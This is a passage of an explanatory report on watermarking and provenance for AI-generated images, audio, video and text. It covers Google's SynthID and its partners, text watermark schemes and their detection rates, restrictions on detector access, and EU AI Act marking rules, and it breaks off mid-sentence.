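Signing also becomes harder to refuse as it spreads. If viewers came to treat every unsigned picture as suspect, as PetaPixel hopes they eventually will, the protester would have to accept the risk of a signed record or probably be disbelieved. At present, so few signed pictures are in circulation that leaving the record out has almost no disadvantage.

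Some privacy protections weaken security, partly because of how they are designed. The Pixel 10 Pro's signature doesn't cover a photo's location, so that people can remove it later, but this also let the researchers change it unnoticed. Golaszewski and colleagues suggest additional signatures that would let an editor delete the location without letting anyone substitute a false one.

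## Image, audio and video watermarks: several companies adopt Google's system

A watermark can survive the re-encoding that strips Content Credentials from a file, but only a matching detector can find it. Until recently, someone with a suspicious picture had to guess which company's AI had made it and then look for that company's detector. Since October 2026, one public website has been able to detect watermarks from four companies, including direct competitors Google and OpenAI. All four use SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermarking system.

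### From pixels to an answer

The image version of SynthID has two parts, which Google DeepMind trains together (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025, *SynthID-Image*). An encoder slightly changes the pixels of a finished picture. A decoder gives each picture a score, which should be high for marked pictures and low for all others. During training, software crops, compresses and rotates the pictures and adjusts both parts until the decoder works despite these changes.

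The encoder can alter a picture only up to a set limit, which keeps the mark hard to see. To test this, the researchers put original and marked pictures side by side and tried to pick out the marked ones. They aimed for a success rate within ten percentage points of the 50% expected from guessing.

The detector reports a picture as marked if its score is above a threshold. Suppose engineers run the decoder on 100,000 unmarked pictures and set the threshold so that only 100 score above it. The false-positive rate, the share of unmarked items that the detector reports as marked, is then 0.1%. A higher threshold would produce fewer false positives but miss more real marks, especially in edited pictures. A detector can also decline to answer when the score is unclear.

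The watermark also carries a payload, a short string of bits. SynthID-O, the version that DeepMind offers to partners, fits 136 bits into a 512-by-512-pixel image. Payloads can distinguish the companies that share the system.

SynthID's encoder works on finished pictures, whichever model made them. DeepMind chose this design so that one system could cover all of Google's image models, present and future. The design also made SynthID easy to offer to competitors, who can add it without redesigning their models.

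### How much a result tells you

Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, reports that SynthID-O detected 99.72% of marked images at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 83.37% for the next best system. These figures are for what Rijo calls worst-case transformations. DeepMind ran the tests itself, on the partner version rather than the public website, and chose the 30 alterations. These were everyday changes, such as rotation, compression and photo filters, at strengths that left the content recognisable. The figures don't measure resistance to a determined attacker, and Gowal and colleagues say that perfect security is impossible.

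Even a 0.1% false-positive rate matters if marked pictures are rare. If 100 out of 100,000 pictures carried the mark, a detector with these error rates would find nearly all of them but also wrongly flag about 100 others, so about half its positive results would be wrong. If 10,000 carried it, about 99% of the positive results would be right. Google may use a stricter threshold on its website, but its FAQ says only that false alarms are very rare.

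The reliability of a negative result depends more on how many companies take part than on the detector's accuracy. Suppose AI made 200 of the 1,000 pictures in a news feed, and half of those 200 came from tools that use SynthID. A nearly perfect detector would find about 100. Of the remaining 900, about 100 would also be AI-made, so a negative result would be misleading about one time in nine. Raising the detection rate from 99.72% to 100% would barely reduce that error, but persuading another large AI company to adopt SynthID could reduce it a lot.

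### Why makers keep detectors closed

Open access to a detector can help people remove watermarks from AI images or forge them on real photographs. Forgery may be the worse problem, because it could lead people to dismiss a real photograph of a crime as fake.

Gowal and colleagues describe three ways to deploy a watermark. A company can keep the system for its own use, offer it to other companies as a service, or publish the encoder or decoder for anyone to run. Each option exposes more of the system to attackers than the one before, and publishing one version may also weaken closely related private versions. A company can update its detector after an attack, but it cannot strengthen the marks in pictures already circulating. The EBU, the association of Europe's public broadcasters, reports that people have built tools that they say remove SynthID marks.

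Google's behaviour mostly fits the security explanation. In May 2025 it offered its detector to journalists, media professionals and researchers through a waiting list, according to Google's *SynthID Detector*. It then opened the detector to everyone but limited its use, a protection that Gowal and colleagues recommend. Google also included rivals' marks when it opened the detector, which a company that cared mainly about keeping rivals out would have had little reason to do.

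### From one company's marks to four

Google announced SynthID in August 2023 and at first used it to mark only its own output. Nvidia became the first outside partner in early 2025, using SynthID to mark videos made with its Cosmos models. Google later let anyone check an image in its Gemini app, but Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* describes a check only for images from Google's own AI. Google added video checks in December 2025.

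On May 19, 2026, OpenAI started adding SynthID, Google's watermark, to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API, which lets other companies' software use its models. OpenAI was the first major rival to put Google's watermark in its own output, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID*. That month InfoQ (2026) also listed Kakao, a South Korean internet company, and ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, among the adopters. OpenAI extended the watermark to audio on July 31, according to an update to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

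Google opened its detector to the public on October 7, as Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. It finds marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, and Google said support for Apple would come "soon".

By then Google had marked more than 180 billion images and videos and 240,000 years of audio (Constantin, 2026, *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*). In May the totals had been 100 billion and 60,000 years, so Google had added roughly 570 million images and videos a day. People were making about one million checks a day in Search, Chrome and the Gemini app, or roughly one for every 570 new items. Gowal and colleagues had expected checks to far outnumber new marks, because social platforms and search engines would scan content automatically. The public figure excludes any private scanning by companies,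 but it suggests that viewers check very few marked pictures.

### What each tool can read

| Tool | Whose marks it finds | Media | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, Search and Chrome | Google | Images, video, audio | One file at a time, on request |
| Google's SynthID Detector | Google, OpenAI, Nvidia, Kakao; Apple announced | Images, video, audio | Sign-in, daily limits, no bulk checking |
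| OpenAI's verification page | OpenAI | Images, audio, PDFs | One file at a time; API for larger users |
| ElevenLabs' Audio Detector | ElevenLabs | Audio | Sign-in |

OpenAI's page also checks for Content Credentials, but again reports only signals from OpenAI's own tools. In May, the company said it aimed to support cross-industry checking in the coming months. So far, Google's website offers this but OpenAI's doesn't.

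Google also treats its own marks better than its partners' in one respect. Simons (2026) points out in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that Gemini finds only the marks of Google's tools. Someone who asks Gemini about a picture from ChatGPT may learn nothing, even though Google's separate website would find the mark. This could be favouritism, or Google may not have updated its older products yet. If Gemini and Search still fail to detect partners' marks a year from now, favouritism will be the more likely explanation.

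The public website requires a Google, Apple or OpenAI account. Simons asked whether Google would offer another way to sign in, but a representative only repeated the three options. Google deletes each upload after returning the result but keeps a fingerprint of it for 24 hours. The deletion may not reassure a newsroom with a leaked video, which must still send the file to Google to check it.

The ban on bulk checking matters more for competitors, because a social platform cannot send millions of uploads through the website and so needs a separate arrangement with Google. InfoQ reported in May that organisations could register for early access to a detection API from Google Cloud, and that Google said it did not store the images. OpenAI also offers an API, but only for its own signals. The ban protects the watermark from people who would study the detector's results, but it also lets Google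 decide which companies can check at scale.

A positive result also may not show how much of an image AI changed. Google's sample result reads that the file "was made or edited with Google AI", which could apply both to a photo with a lamppost removed and to a fully generated scene. For video and audio, the detector does show which segments carry the watermark.

### What happened to ElevenLabs

ElevenLabs appeared on the May list of adopters but not on Google's October website, though it did begin using SynthID. In *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID*, Fletcher announced that the company had started marking speech generated by free users and would soon cover everything else. Sood (2026) reported the move on June 26 in *As AI voices get harder to spot, ElevenLabs adopts Google's SynthID*. In *Is my audio being watermarked right now?*, ElevenLabs said it planned to cover all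 subscription tiers and audio products during July.

But ElevenLabs launched its own detector alongside the watermark. It told users in *How can I check whether a piece of audio was generated by ElevenLabs?* that Google's tools "cannot yet detect" ElevenLabs audio. It said elsewhere that its own detector would not find SynthID marks from Google, Nvidia or OpenAI.

An early ElevenLabs help page named SynthID and the partnership with Google. By August, ElevenLabs had reworded the page to describe watermarking in general, without mentioning either. ElevenLabs now tells users in *Audio detector* that no other platform can detect its watermarks.

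ElevenLabs adopted Google's technology but did not join the shared detection system, and its marks can still be read only with its own tool. It still watermarks its audio, but it may have replaced SynthID or just stopped using the name. Either way, counting the companies that adopt a watermark can overstate how many can read one another's marks.

### Why use a competitor's watermark?

OpenAI says it wants people to know where media comes from, and that a watermark can preserve a signal when metadata is lost. These reasons for using a watermark don't explain why it chose Google's. OpenAI had already used an audio watermark of its own in Voice Engine, its voice-cloning system, so it had some ability to build one.

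Cost is a likely reason for companies to adopt SynthID. A company that builds its own watermark has to train it, test it against edits and attacks, and support every old version for as long as marked files circulate, whereas SynthID already worked at enormous scale. ElevenLabs said it chose SynthID because the watermark had done well in its tests, survived common edits and did not delay the start of playback.

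The law probably affected the timing. Fletcher mentions that a growing number of jurisdictions require machine-readable marks, and OpenAI said it extended its provenance work to text in October to comply with the EU's AI Act. A company facing a deadline has good reason to license a finished system, even from a rival. However, OpenAI did not give the law as its reason for marking images in May.

Marking also costs OpenAI little in competition with Google, which was already marking all of its own images.

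Google's detector becomes more useful with each partner. Google may also benefit in search and AI development, because Gowal and colleagues expect detectors to scan material for web search and for training data. If Google can recognise OpenAI's pictures, it can label them in search results or keep them out of its training data. Google has not said that it uses partners' marks for either purpose.

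### Who holds the keys

The arrangement would be less risky for OpenAI if it controlled its own keys and could keep checking its images without Google. OpenAI and ElevenLabs announced their partnerships without disclosing a price, the length of the licence or who holds the keys.

According to the DeepMind paper, when Google offers SynthID as a service, partners may receive their own secrets, payloads can separate one customer's marks from another's, and each partner can decide whether to open detection to the public. The ElevenLabs case suggests that this separation works in practice, because the company used SynthID while Google's public tools could not read its marks. Google may still have been able to read them privately.

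OpenAI's verification page doesn't settle who runs the decoder either. OpenAI might run it on its own computers or send each file to a service that Google operates. In the second case, Google could see how often people check OpenAI's pictures and could cut off the service.

### Interoperability or dependence

This is real interoperability for someone checking a single picture. They can upload the file without knowing which of the four companies' tools made it, and the check is free. Content Credentials have worked less well on most social platforms.

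But the system stays open only as long as Google allows it. Email providers can check a competitor's DMARC records themselves, and certificate issuers can catch a rival that tampers with its log, but SynthID offers neither protection. OpenAI could upload its own marked pictures to see whether Google's website recognises them, but an outsider who gets a negative result cannot independently tell whether the mark was absent or the detector failed.

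OpenAI would also find it hard to leave SynthID completely. It could switch to another watermark for new pictures fairly easily, because SynthID works separately from the image generator. But its older pictures would still carry SynthID marks, and somebody would have to keep a detector that can read them. The longer OpenAI uses SynthID, the more of these pictures there will be. OpenAI's Content Credentials reduce the risk, but they are often missing from the files that need a watermark.

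Google has widened access at each stage so far, and these concerns do not mean that it is misusing its position. A published contract guaranteeing partners long-term detection, even after they leave, would remove much of the concern. So would having an independent operator run the shared detector.

### Who stays outside

Meta runs a separate checker for pictures from its Muse Image models. According to Constantin, Reuters found in July 2026 that the checker missed some of Meta's own images after they were cropped. Midjourney, a popular image generator, is not on Google's list either. Checks also find no watermark in files made before a company joined, including every OpenAI image made before May 19, 2026.

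Open-weight models are harder to watermark because their developers publish the trained model for anyone to run on their own computer. SynthID adds its mark after the model has finished a picture, so a company that runs a model as an online service can apply it to everything users make, but a person who runs the model at home can skip that step. Some other watermarks work inside the generator, but a user who controls the model can modify the generator too. Publishing SynthID's encoder for open-weight developers would not stop users from skipping the watermark, and it would expose the system to the attacks that closed access is meant to prevent.

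Nvidia offers its Cosmos models through a service on its website and also lets developers download them. Google's 2025 announcement of the partnership covered videos generated through the website service, where Nvidia controls what happens after generation.

The Next Web notes that many image tools have little incentive to adopt provenance standards, and some users will choose those tools because they leave no mark. Google's detector will therefore work best on pictures from people who never thought about hiding where the pictures came from. Such pictures can still mislead when someone else reposts them without the original caption.

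## Text watermarks: separate keys and restricted detectors

Google's public SynthID website checks pictures, video and audio from four companies, but not text. Two large AI companies announced text watermarks in 2026 to comply with the EU's AI Act, Anthropic in August and OpenAI in October. Each company has its own secret key and lets only approved organisations use its detector. A teacher who suspects an essay was written by AI cannot check it for either watermark without that company's permission.

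### How a key picks the next word

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, and software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that starts "The weather today was cold and". The next word could easily be "overcast" or "grey", and most readers wouldn't care which.

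A watermark changes the source of the randomness in word choice. The software feeds the secret key and the last few tokens into a function that produces a number between 0 and 1 for each candidate word. The numbers look random, but anyone with the key can recompute them and check whether a text contains more words with high numbers than chance would likely explain.

In 2022 Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, proposed a rule for using these numbers, which Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, set out. If a word has probability p and number r, the software computes r^(1/p) and picks the word with the highest result. With three candidates and made-up numbers, it works like this:

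| Word | Probability p | Number r | r^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| overcast | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| windy | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.03 |

The software writes "overcast", although the model thought "grey" more likely. After other preceding words the numbers would be different and "grey" might win.

Over many contexts, the rule picks each word at the rate set by the model's probability for it, p. Choosing the highest r^(1/p) is the same as choosing the lowest −ln(r)/p. If r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, then −ln(r)/p behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens at an average rate of p per minute. The rule therefore picks the word whose event happens first. If three words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the rule picks the first one half the time.

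The rule always picks the same word when the key and the preceding words are the same, so a model's answers to a repeated prompt become less varied.

### SynthID-Text and textGrain

SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, chooses each token through a tournament. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) explains that the software draws several candidates using the model's own probabilities, so a likely token can enter more than once. The software gives each candidate a number derived from the key and the preceding tokens, and the candidate with the higher number wins each match. Suppose the draw produces "grey", "overcast", "grey" and "windy". "Overcast" might beat the first "grey", and the second "grey" might beat "windy". "Overcast" and "grey" would then meet in the final with new numbers.

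To see how this leaves a trace, suppose each number is 0 or 1 with equal chance and a coin toss settles ties. When two different words are compared, the winner has a 1 three times out of four, because it has a 0 only if both words do. A word chosen without the key has a 1 half the time. More rounds make the watermark stronger. SynthID-Text has one setting that leaves the probabilities of any single answer unchanged and another that distorts them slightly to strengthen the watermark.

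OpenAI's method, textGrain, limits how much of each word choice the key controls. The limit depends on the choice's entropy, which is zero when only one word is possible and higher when many words are about equally likely. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) describes how the software sorts the vocabulary into groups, uses the key to score them, and steers the choice toward high-scoring groups. It stops when the key has used up a set share of the entropy and leaves the rest to chance, so answers to a repeated prompt can still vary.

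Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee proved that this design makes the mark harder to find. In their analysis, a share of about n^(−a) of a text's n tokens still carries the mark after editing, and the model's uncertainty about each token is about n^(−b). As n grows, a detector can find Aaronson's mark if 2a + b is below 1. It can find textGrain's only if a + b is below 1/2, at least when the table of scores has a fixed number of columns. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.4, 2a + b is 0.8 and a + b is 0.6, so a detector can find Aaronson's mark but not textGrain's. The theorem applies to very long texts and doesn't predict how often a detector will succeed on a 300-word essay. The two researchers also built a toy method that preserves as much randomness as textGrain and stays detectable where textGrain does not, so preserving some randomness need not reduce detectability this much.

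### How the evidence adds up

A detector for Aaronson's method recomputes r for every token and adds up −ln(1 − r). A token with r = 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with r = 0.99 adds 4.61. Unmarked text averages 1 per token, because its words were chosen independently of the key. If every token were a choice between two equally likely words, marked text would average 1.5.

For 200 tokens, unmarked text would then score about 200 and marked text about 300. Unmarked text scores above 234 only 1% of the time, so a detector with that threshold would catch nearly all marked passages. For 20 tokens, the same false-positive rate requires a threshold of about 32, but marked text averages only 30, so the detector would miss more than half of the marked passages.

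Factual text has the same problem at any length. Anthropic points out that after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only right continuation is "Mathematica", so the watermark cannot affect the choice of word. If the model had a real choice at only 20 of 200 tokens, the marked passage would score about 210, well below the threshold. Much computer code is equally constrained, although its comments allow more choice.

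Changing a word removes its own evidence and also alters the numbers for the tokens that follow it. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that both SynthID-Text and textGrain use the four preceding tokens. A token therefore keeps its evidence only if it and the four before it all survive. If an editor changes a quarter of the tokens at random, about 24% (0.75^5) keep their evidence. In the two-word example, the score of a 200-token passage would fall from about 300 to about 224, below the threshold.

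A watermarking method that uses only one preceding token survives editing better. But Dao and colleagues found that its false-positive rate depends more on the particular key, because common word pairs get the same numbers each time they appear.

### Who marks text and who can check it

| Company | Method | Text it marks | Who can use the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text | Output of supported Claude models, worldwide | Approved organisations, in private preview |
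| OpenAI | textGrain | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU; API customers who opt in | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
| Google | SynthID-Text | Gemini, since 2024 | No public detector for Gemini's text |

Milis and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, list the company's TextSeal among the methods in production but do not name the products that use it. TextSeal switches at random between two keys, which makes repeated answers more varied. Microsoft has signed the EU's voluntary code on marking AI content. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Claude text carries Anthropic's mark when customers get it through Microsoft's Foundry service or through Amazon's and Google's cloud services.

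Anthropic first added the watermark to new models and has since added it to many older ones. Some of those older models may not mark text reliably if a customer changes the settings that control how randomly the model chooses words. The company applies the watermark worldwide because it had no durable way to limit the mark to a region. Users cannot turn the watermark off.

OpenAI limited its text watermark by region. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that the company was "not making text watermarking a global default at launch" and wanted to learn from feedback. API customers in any country can turn the watermark on for select models, but it is off by default.

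These choices matter commercially because some customers dislike the mark. Nemecek and colleagues cite press reports of people cancelling Claude subscriptions in protest. A GitHub tool meant to remove the mark collected more than 10,000 endorsements within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. These reactions are some support for the argument that a company loses users by marking its output before its competitors do. The evidence is weak because nobody has reported how many people left, and Google had been marking Gemini's text for about two years without a comparable protest.

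The most common complaint was that the watermark would make code worse. Nemecek and colleagues tested this using the public version of SynthID-Text on two freely downloadable models, Gemma and Llama. On Gemma, 61.8% of the watermarked programs passed their tests, against 61.4% of the unwatermarked ones. On Llama, watermarking lowered the pass rate from 63.8% to 60.7%. For ordinary prose, watermarking had no more effect than running the model again with a different random starting point. The complaint therefore seems mostly wrong about the method, though outsiders can't run the same comparison on Claude because Anthropic has not released matching outputs with and without the watermark.

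### How often detectors find the mark

Rijo reports that in OpenAI's own tests on psychology text, its detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages (roughly 150 words) and 95% of 400-token passages (roughly 300 words). OpenAI set the detector to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked text. Detection was "substantially lower" for mathematics, where the model has fewer words to choose from. After a quarter of the words were changed, the detection rate was only 17%.

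At that rate, a teacher learns very little from a negative result. Suppose a teacher checks 100 essays that students wrote themselves and 100 that ChatGPT wrote with the watermark on, and students have changed a quarter of the words in the ChatGPT essays. The detector would flag 17 of the ChatGPT essays and one of the students' own. Of the 182 essays it did not flag, ChatGPT would have written 83, or 46%, compared with 50% before the check.

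Nemecek and colleagues got lower detection rates for SynthID-Text on unedited prose, also at a false-positive rate of 1%. Their detector identified the watermark in 39% of 200-token passages from both models, and in 56% to 59% of 400-token passages. It did little better than chance on code. On average, more than a quarter of the code samples were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark.

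The gap doesn't show that textGrain works better, because the two tests used different models and subjects, and Nemecek and colleagues used a simple detector that averages the tournament numbers. OpenAI says textGrain matched or beat the other methods it tested, including SynthID-Text, but its announcement gave no figures for the comparison. On much longer passages of 1,000 tokens, Dao and colleagues detected 97.8% of SynthID-Text's marks with a simple detector and 99.9% of textGrain's with a detector they built from OpenAI's technical report. Passage length probably matters more to a user than the choice between these two methods.

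Even a correct positive result doesn't mean that AI wrote the text. Anthropic says a light proofread by Claude may leave too few of its words to detect, but a translation by Claude carries the full watermark because Claude chose every word. A student who writes an essay in Spanish and has Claude translate it would hand in watermarked text whose ideas are all the student's own. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that AI-assisted writing can therefore look AI-generated.

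### The same method with different keys

Anthropic and Google both use SynthID-Text, but Anthropic says its key cannot show whether another company's AI wrote a text. If Anthropic ran its detector on text from Gemini, the detector would compute numbers from Anthropic's key. Gemini's word choices depended on numbers from Google's key, which are unrelated to Anthropic's. The text would therefore score like unmarked text, however strong Google's mark was.

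Google has released software for SynthID-Text, and OpenAI plans to do the same for textGrain. Either release lets other companies mark text with their own keys, but finding the marks in Gemini's or ChatGPT's text still requires Google's or OpenAI's key.

Companies could share more if they wanted to. Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* explains that models can share a watermark and a detector if they use the same tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) and someone trains the detector on examples from all of them. Competing companies usually have their own tokenizers, so sharing is easier among one developer's models than between Claude and Gemini. Sharing is also harder for text than for pictures, because these text watermarks work while the model is choosing its words and each company has to build the mark into its own system.

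Text that passes through two companies' models is harder still to trace. If ChatGPT drafts a report and Claude rewrites it, the rewrite will probably destroy most of OpenAI's watermark and add Anthropic's. Someone who checked only with Anthropic would learn about Claude's involvement but not ChatGPT's.

### False alarms from ten detectors

A publisher that wanted to check manuscripts for every company's watermark would need every company's detector, and the false alarms would accumulate. If ten detectors each wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked texts, and their errors were independent, about 9.6% of unmarked manuscripts would get at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99^10). That share would be lower if the same manuscripts tended to fool several detectors.

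Each detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1% to bring the joint rate down to 1%, since 0.999^10 is about 0.99. In the earlier two-word example, this would raise the threshold for a 200-token passage from 234 to about 247. An untouched passage that scored 300 would still be flagged, but a partly edited one that scored 240 would now be missed.

The publisher probably couldn't make this adjustment itself. OpenAI's detector reports only whether it finds a watermark, and Nemecek and colleagues say that existing detectors generally compute a score but give outsiders only the verdict. Each company would have to set a stricter threshold to make its competitors' detectors more useful, and would then detect fewer of its own watermarks.

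The calculation also assumes that an advertised false-positive rate of 1% is accurate. Dao and colleagues tested this with 1,000 random keys for each method and up to 10,000 unmarked texts from each of 12 collections. A method can average 1% over all possible keys even if some keys have a much higher rate, and a company normally uses one key for everything. In their reimplementation of textGrain, the average stayed near 1%, but on the worst collection 4.5% of the keys had a rate above 1.5%.

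They found a much larger problem with the more advanced SynthID-Text detector, which needs sample texts to set its threshold. When they set the threshold using ordinary web pages, the detector worked well on similar pages but wrongly flagged over a third of unmarked Python code on average. Nobody outside Google and Anthropic knows whether either company uses this detector or which samples set its threshold. If just one of the publisher's ten detectors had this fault, at least a third of unmarked code would be wrongly flagged, however careful the other nine companies were.

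Dao and colleagues recommend much stricter thresholds where a false accusation would be serious. For a target false-positive rate of 1%, they suggest running the test at a nominal rate of 0.0025%, which kept the actual rate below 1.5% for every key they tried. On 1,000-token passages, this barely lowered textGrain's success rate but reduced the simpler SynthID-Text detector's from 97.8% to 93.4%. Success rates fall more on short passages. A stricter threshold doesn't fix the detector that failed on code, because its error rate holds only for text like its samples.

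### Should the detectors be open?

OpenAI cites "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives" as its reason for keeping the detector off the public web. It gave similar reasons in 2024 for not releasing a text watermark at all. At OpenAI's scale, even a low error rate produces many false accusations. If universities checked a million honest essays, a 1% error rate would wrongly flag 10,000 of them. OpenAI also worried about people writing in a second language, who rely more on AI for help. A watermark detector should not mistake their style for a machine's, since it tests only for the pattern made with the key. But it may correctly find a mark left by legitimate translation or polishing, which a teacher could take for cheating.

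Nadav Ziv argues in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire* (2026) that these tools may leave people worse off by making them too quick to trust content marked as genuine.

The other side can reply that restricting the watermark detector may not prevent many accusations, because teachers who cannot use OpenAI's detector may turn to commercial tools instead. Tools such as GPTZero and Pangram already judge whether text sounds AI-written, without using any company's key. Dao and colleagues note that such tools offer no guaranteed limit on false positives.

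Restriction also makes a positive result hard to challenge. *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, a note by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, points out that neither writers nor readers can independently confirm what a detector found. Nemecek and colleagues add that Anthropic will calibrate its detector, decide who may use it and settle disputes about its results. Opening the detector would let an accused student check whether the result was reproducible, but the student would still need to know the real error rate for that kind of essay, which no company has published.

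Security is another reason for caution, as it is with image detectors. Milis and colleagues measured how much access to a text detector would help an attacker. A yes-or-no answer gave very little help with forgery and only a modest advantage in removing watermarks, because ordinary rewording already removes many of them. Detailed scores for each token made forgery far easier. These results justify hiding the scores, but they are a weaker reason to refuse everyone a yes-or-no answer. Hiding the scores is a problem for the publisher with ten detectors, which needs some of the detail that would also help a forger.

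The risks of text detection explain the restrictions better than rivalry does. Text watermarks are easier to lose than marks in other media, and false alarms can lead to accusations against individual writers. The EU's code also allows companies to restrict text detectors, so opening them would be a voluntary risk with little commercial benefit. If companies mainly wanted to keep competitors out, they would have as much reason to close their other verification tools. But OpenAI lets anyone, including its competitors, check images and audio for its marks, and Anthropic has a free public tool for reading the signed records on Claude's files.

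For now, access depends on the kind of organisation asking. Anthropic accepts requests from regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups. It also accepts selected businesses that must check their own Claude output to comply with the law. OpenAI decides case by case. A newspaper or university may get access, but it has to apply to each company separately. A teacher at a school without access has no detector to use. Neither company's list includes competing AI companies or social platforms that might want to check large amounts of text.

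## Marking laws: what they require companies to share

Anthropic and OpenAI added text watermarks to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act requires an AI company to mark its own output and make the mark detectable, but not to look for a competitor's marks. California and China require large platforms to look for marks that other companies attached, though California's requirement is not due to start until January 2027.

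### What Article 50(2) requires

The EU duty falls on providers, the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market. Under Article 50(2) of the Act, a provider whose system generates audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated or manipulated. Its methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". Feasibility depends on the type of content, the cost and the state of the art.

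The Article does not define "interoperable", the important word for competitors. It could mean that one company's tools must read another company's marks, or only that outsiders must have some practical way to check each mark. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) approved guidelines on Article 50 on July 20, but postponed their application until every language version was ready. The law firm William Fry notes that the guidelines are not binding and that the Court of Justice ultimately decides what the Act means.

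The duty took effect on August 2, 2026. Systems already on the market had until December 2. Faegre Drinker, another law firm, attributes this extension to a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the maximum would be €3 billion.

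### The Code of Practice

Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues turned the Article into detailed commitments in the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which the Commission published on June 10, 2026. CADE Project's *EU AI transparency code enters final drafting stage* reports that industry, civil society and researchers disagreed during drafting about how strict the detection requirements should be.

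Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found it adequate on July 8 and 9, according to Reed Smith. Signatories can therefore rely on its measures to demonstrate compliance anywhere in the EU. A company that complies another way must show that its methods are good enough, and the Commission warns that national authorities will each make their own assessment. Signing does not conclusively prove compliance, but it is probably cheaper for a company with customers in many countries.

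### Two layers of marking and a free detector

A signatory must normally put two marks on images, audio, video and formatted documents such as PDFs: digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, said the drafters had discussed that threshold with major providers, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. She was concerned that watermarking could harm the quality of very short texts. Detection is also less reliable on short passages.

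The signatory must also provide a free detector for its own marks, as a published specification, software or an online service. The detector must be open to the general public if they may see the content. Companies with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use, but regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and civil society groups must always get unlimited free access. Google's public SynthID website has daily limits, so Google needs to offer newsrooms another way to use the detector.

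The Code by Bontcheva and colleagues makes an exception for text, letting companies restrict detectors to verified experts because the results may mislead other people. This restriction is supposed to last only until better methods become the state of the art, but the Code sets no date or error rate at which it must end. For detectors in general, it calls for low error rates but sets no maximum. Companies may test their detectors against internal benchmarks until recognised ones exist.

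Some less prominent rules would help people who depend on a company's detector. Anyone who checks a file can ask for a signed copy of the result, with a hash of the file and the time of the check. An accused student could use this to prove what the detector reported, but not that the result was correct. A company may process uploads only for detection and a few related purposes, such as preventing abuse, and must delete them immediately afterwards. This partly addresses a rival's concern that using the detector would reveal what it checks.

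A company that replaces its detector must also ensure that the new one can read old marks. If OpenAI stopped using SynthID, it would still have to provide a way to detect the SynthID marks in its older pictures. The rule establishes OpenAI's duty to the public but does not settle whether Google would have to keep supplying the technology.

### What happens to another company's marks

Suppose someone makes a picture with Google's Gemini, edits it with ChatGPT and posts it on Instagram. Google, OpenAI and Meta, which owns Instagram, have all signed the provider section of the Code.

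Google must attach signed metadata and a watermark to the picture. When the user uploads it to ChatGPT, OpenAI must make its best efforts to keep Google's metadata if an open standard makes the metadata recognisable and keeping it is technically feasible. OpenAI must then add its own two marks. The retention rule covers only metadata, so OpenAI has no equivalent duty to preserve Google's watermark.

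Meta's position is different because it is now distributing the content. The Code uses "will" for measures that signatories must follow and "encouraged" for optional ones. It only encourages signatories that run a platform or search engine to preserve metadata there, so Instagram could strip both companies' metadata without breaching the Code.

The Code's drafters had little room to demand more. According to the European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the Code adds no duties to those in the AI Act. Article 50(2) of the Act concerns what a provider does with its own output. The EU's Digital Services Act applies to large platforms and lists prominent marking of deepfakes among the measures they may take to reduce risks, but it does not require them to read any particular company's proof.

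The Code may still improve how platforms read one another's metadata. In Indicator's March 2026 audit, Meta's generator used only an unsigned field, which LinkedIn did not read. As a signatory, Meta has to use signed metadata and follow established standards. If it adopts the C2PA format, LinkedIn could start labelling Meta's pictures without changing its own software. Anyone can verify signed metadata, so a rule requiring it also makes checking easier for rivals, unlike a rule requiring a secret-key watermark.

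### An interoperability solution by February 2027

Measure 3.4 of the Code, on interoperability, begins with the broad aim that people should be able to detect AI content regardless of the marking technique, as far as technically feasible. The specific duties are narrower, and Bontcheva and colleagues introduce them in stages because they found established interoperability standards only for signed metadata.

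Since August 2, signatories have had to use established standards for metadata. For watermarks and other marks, they must tell the Commission and other interested parties how to reach and integrate their detectors. By February 2, 2027, each signatory must also adopt at least one of these solutions:

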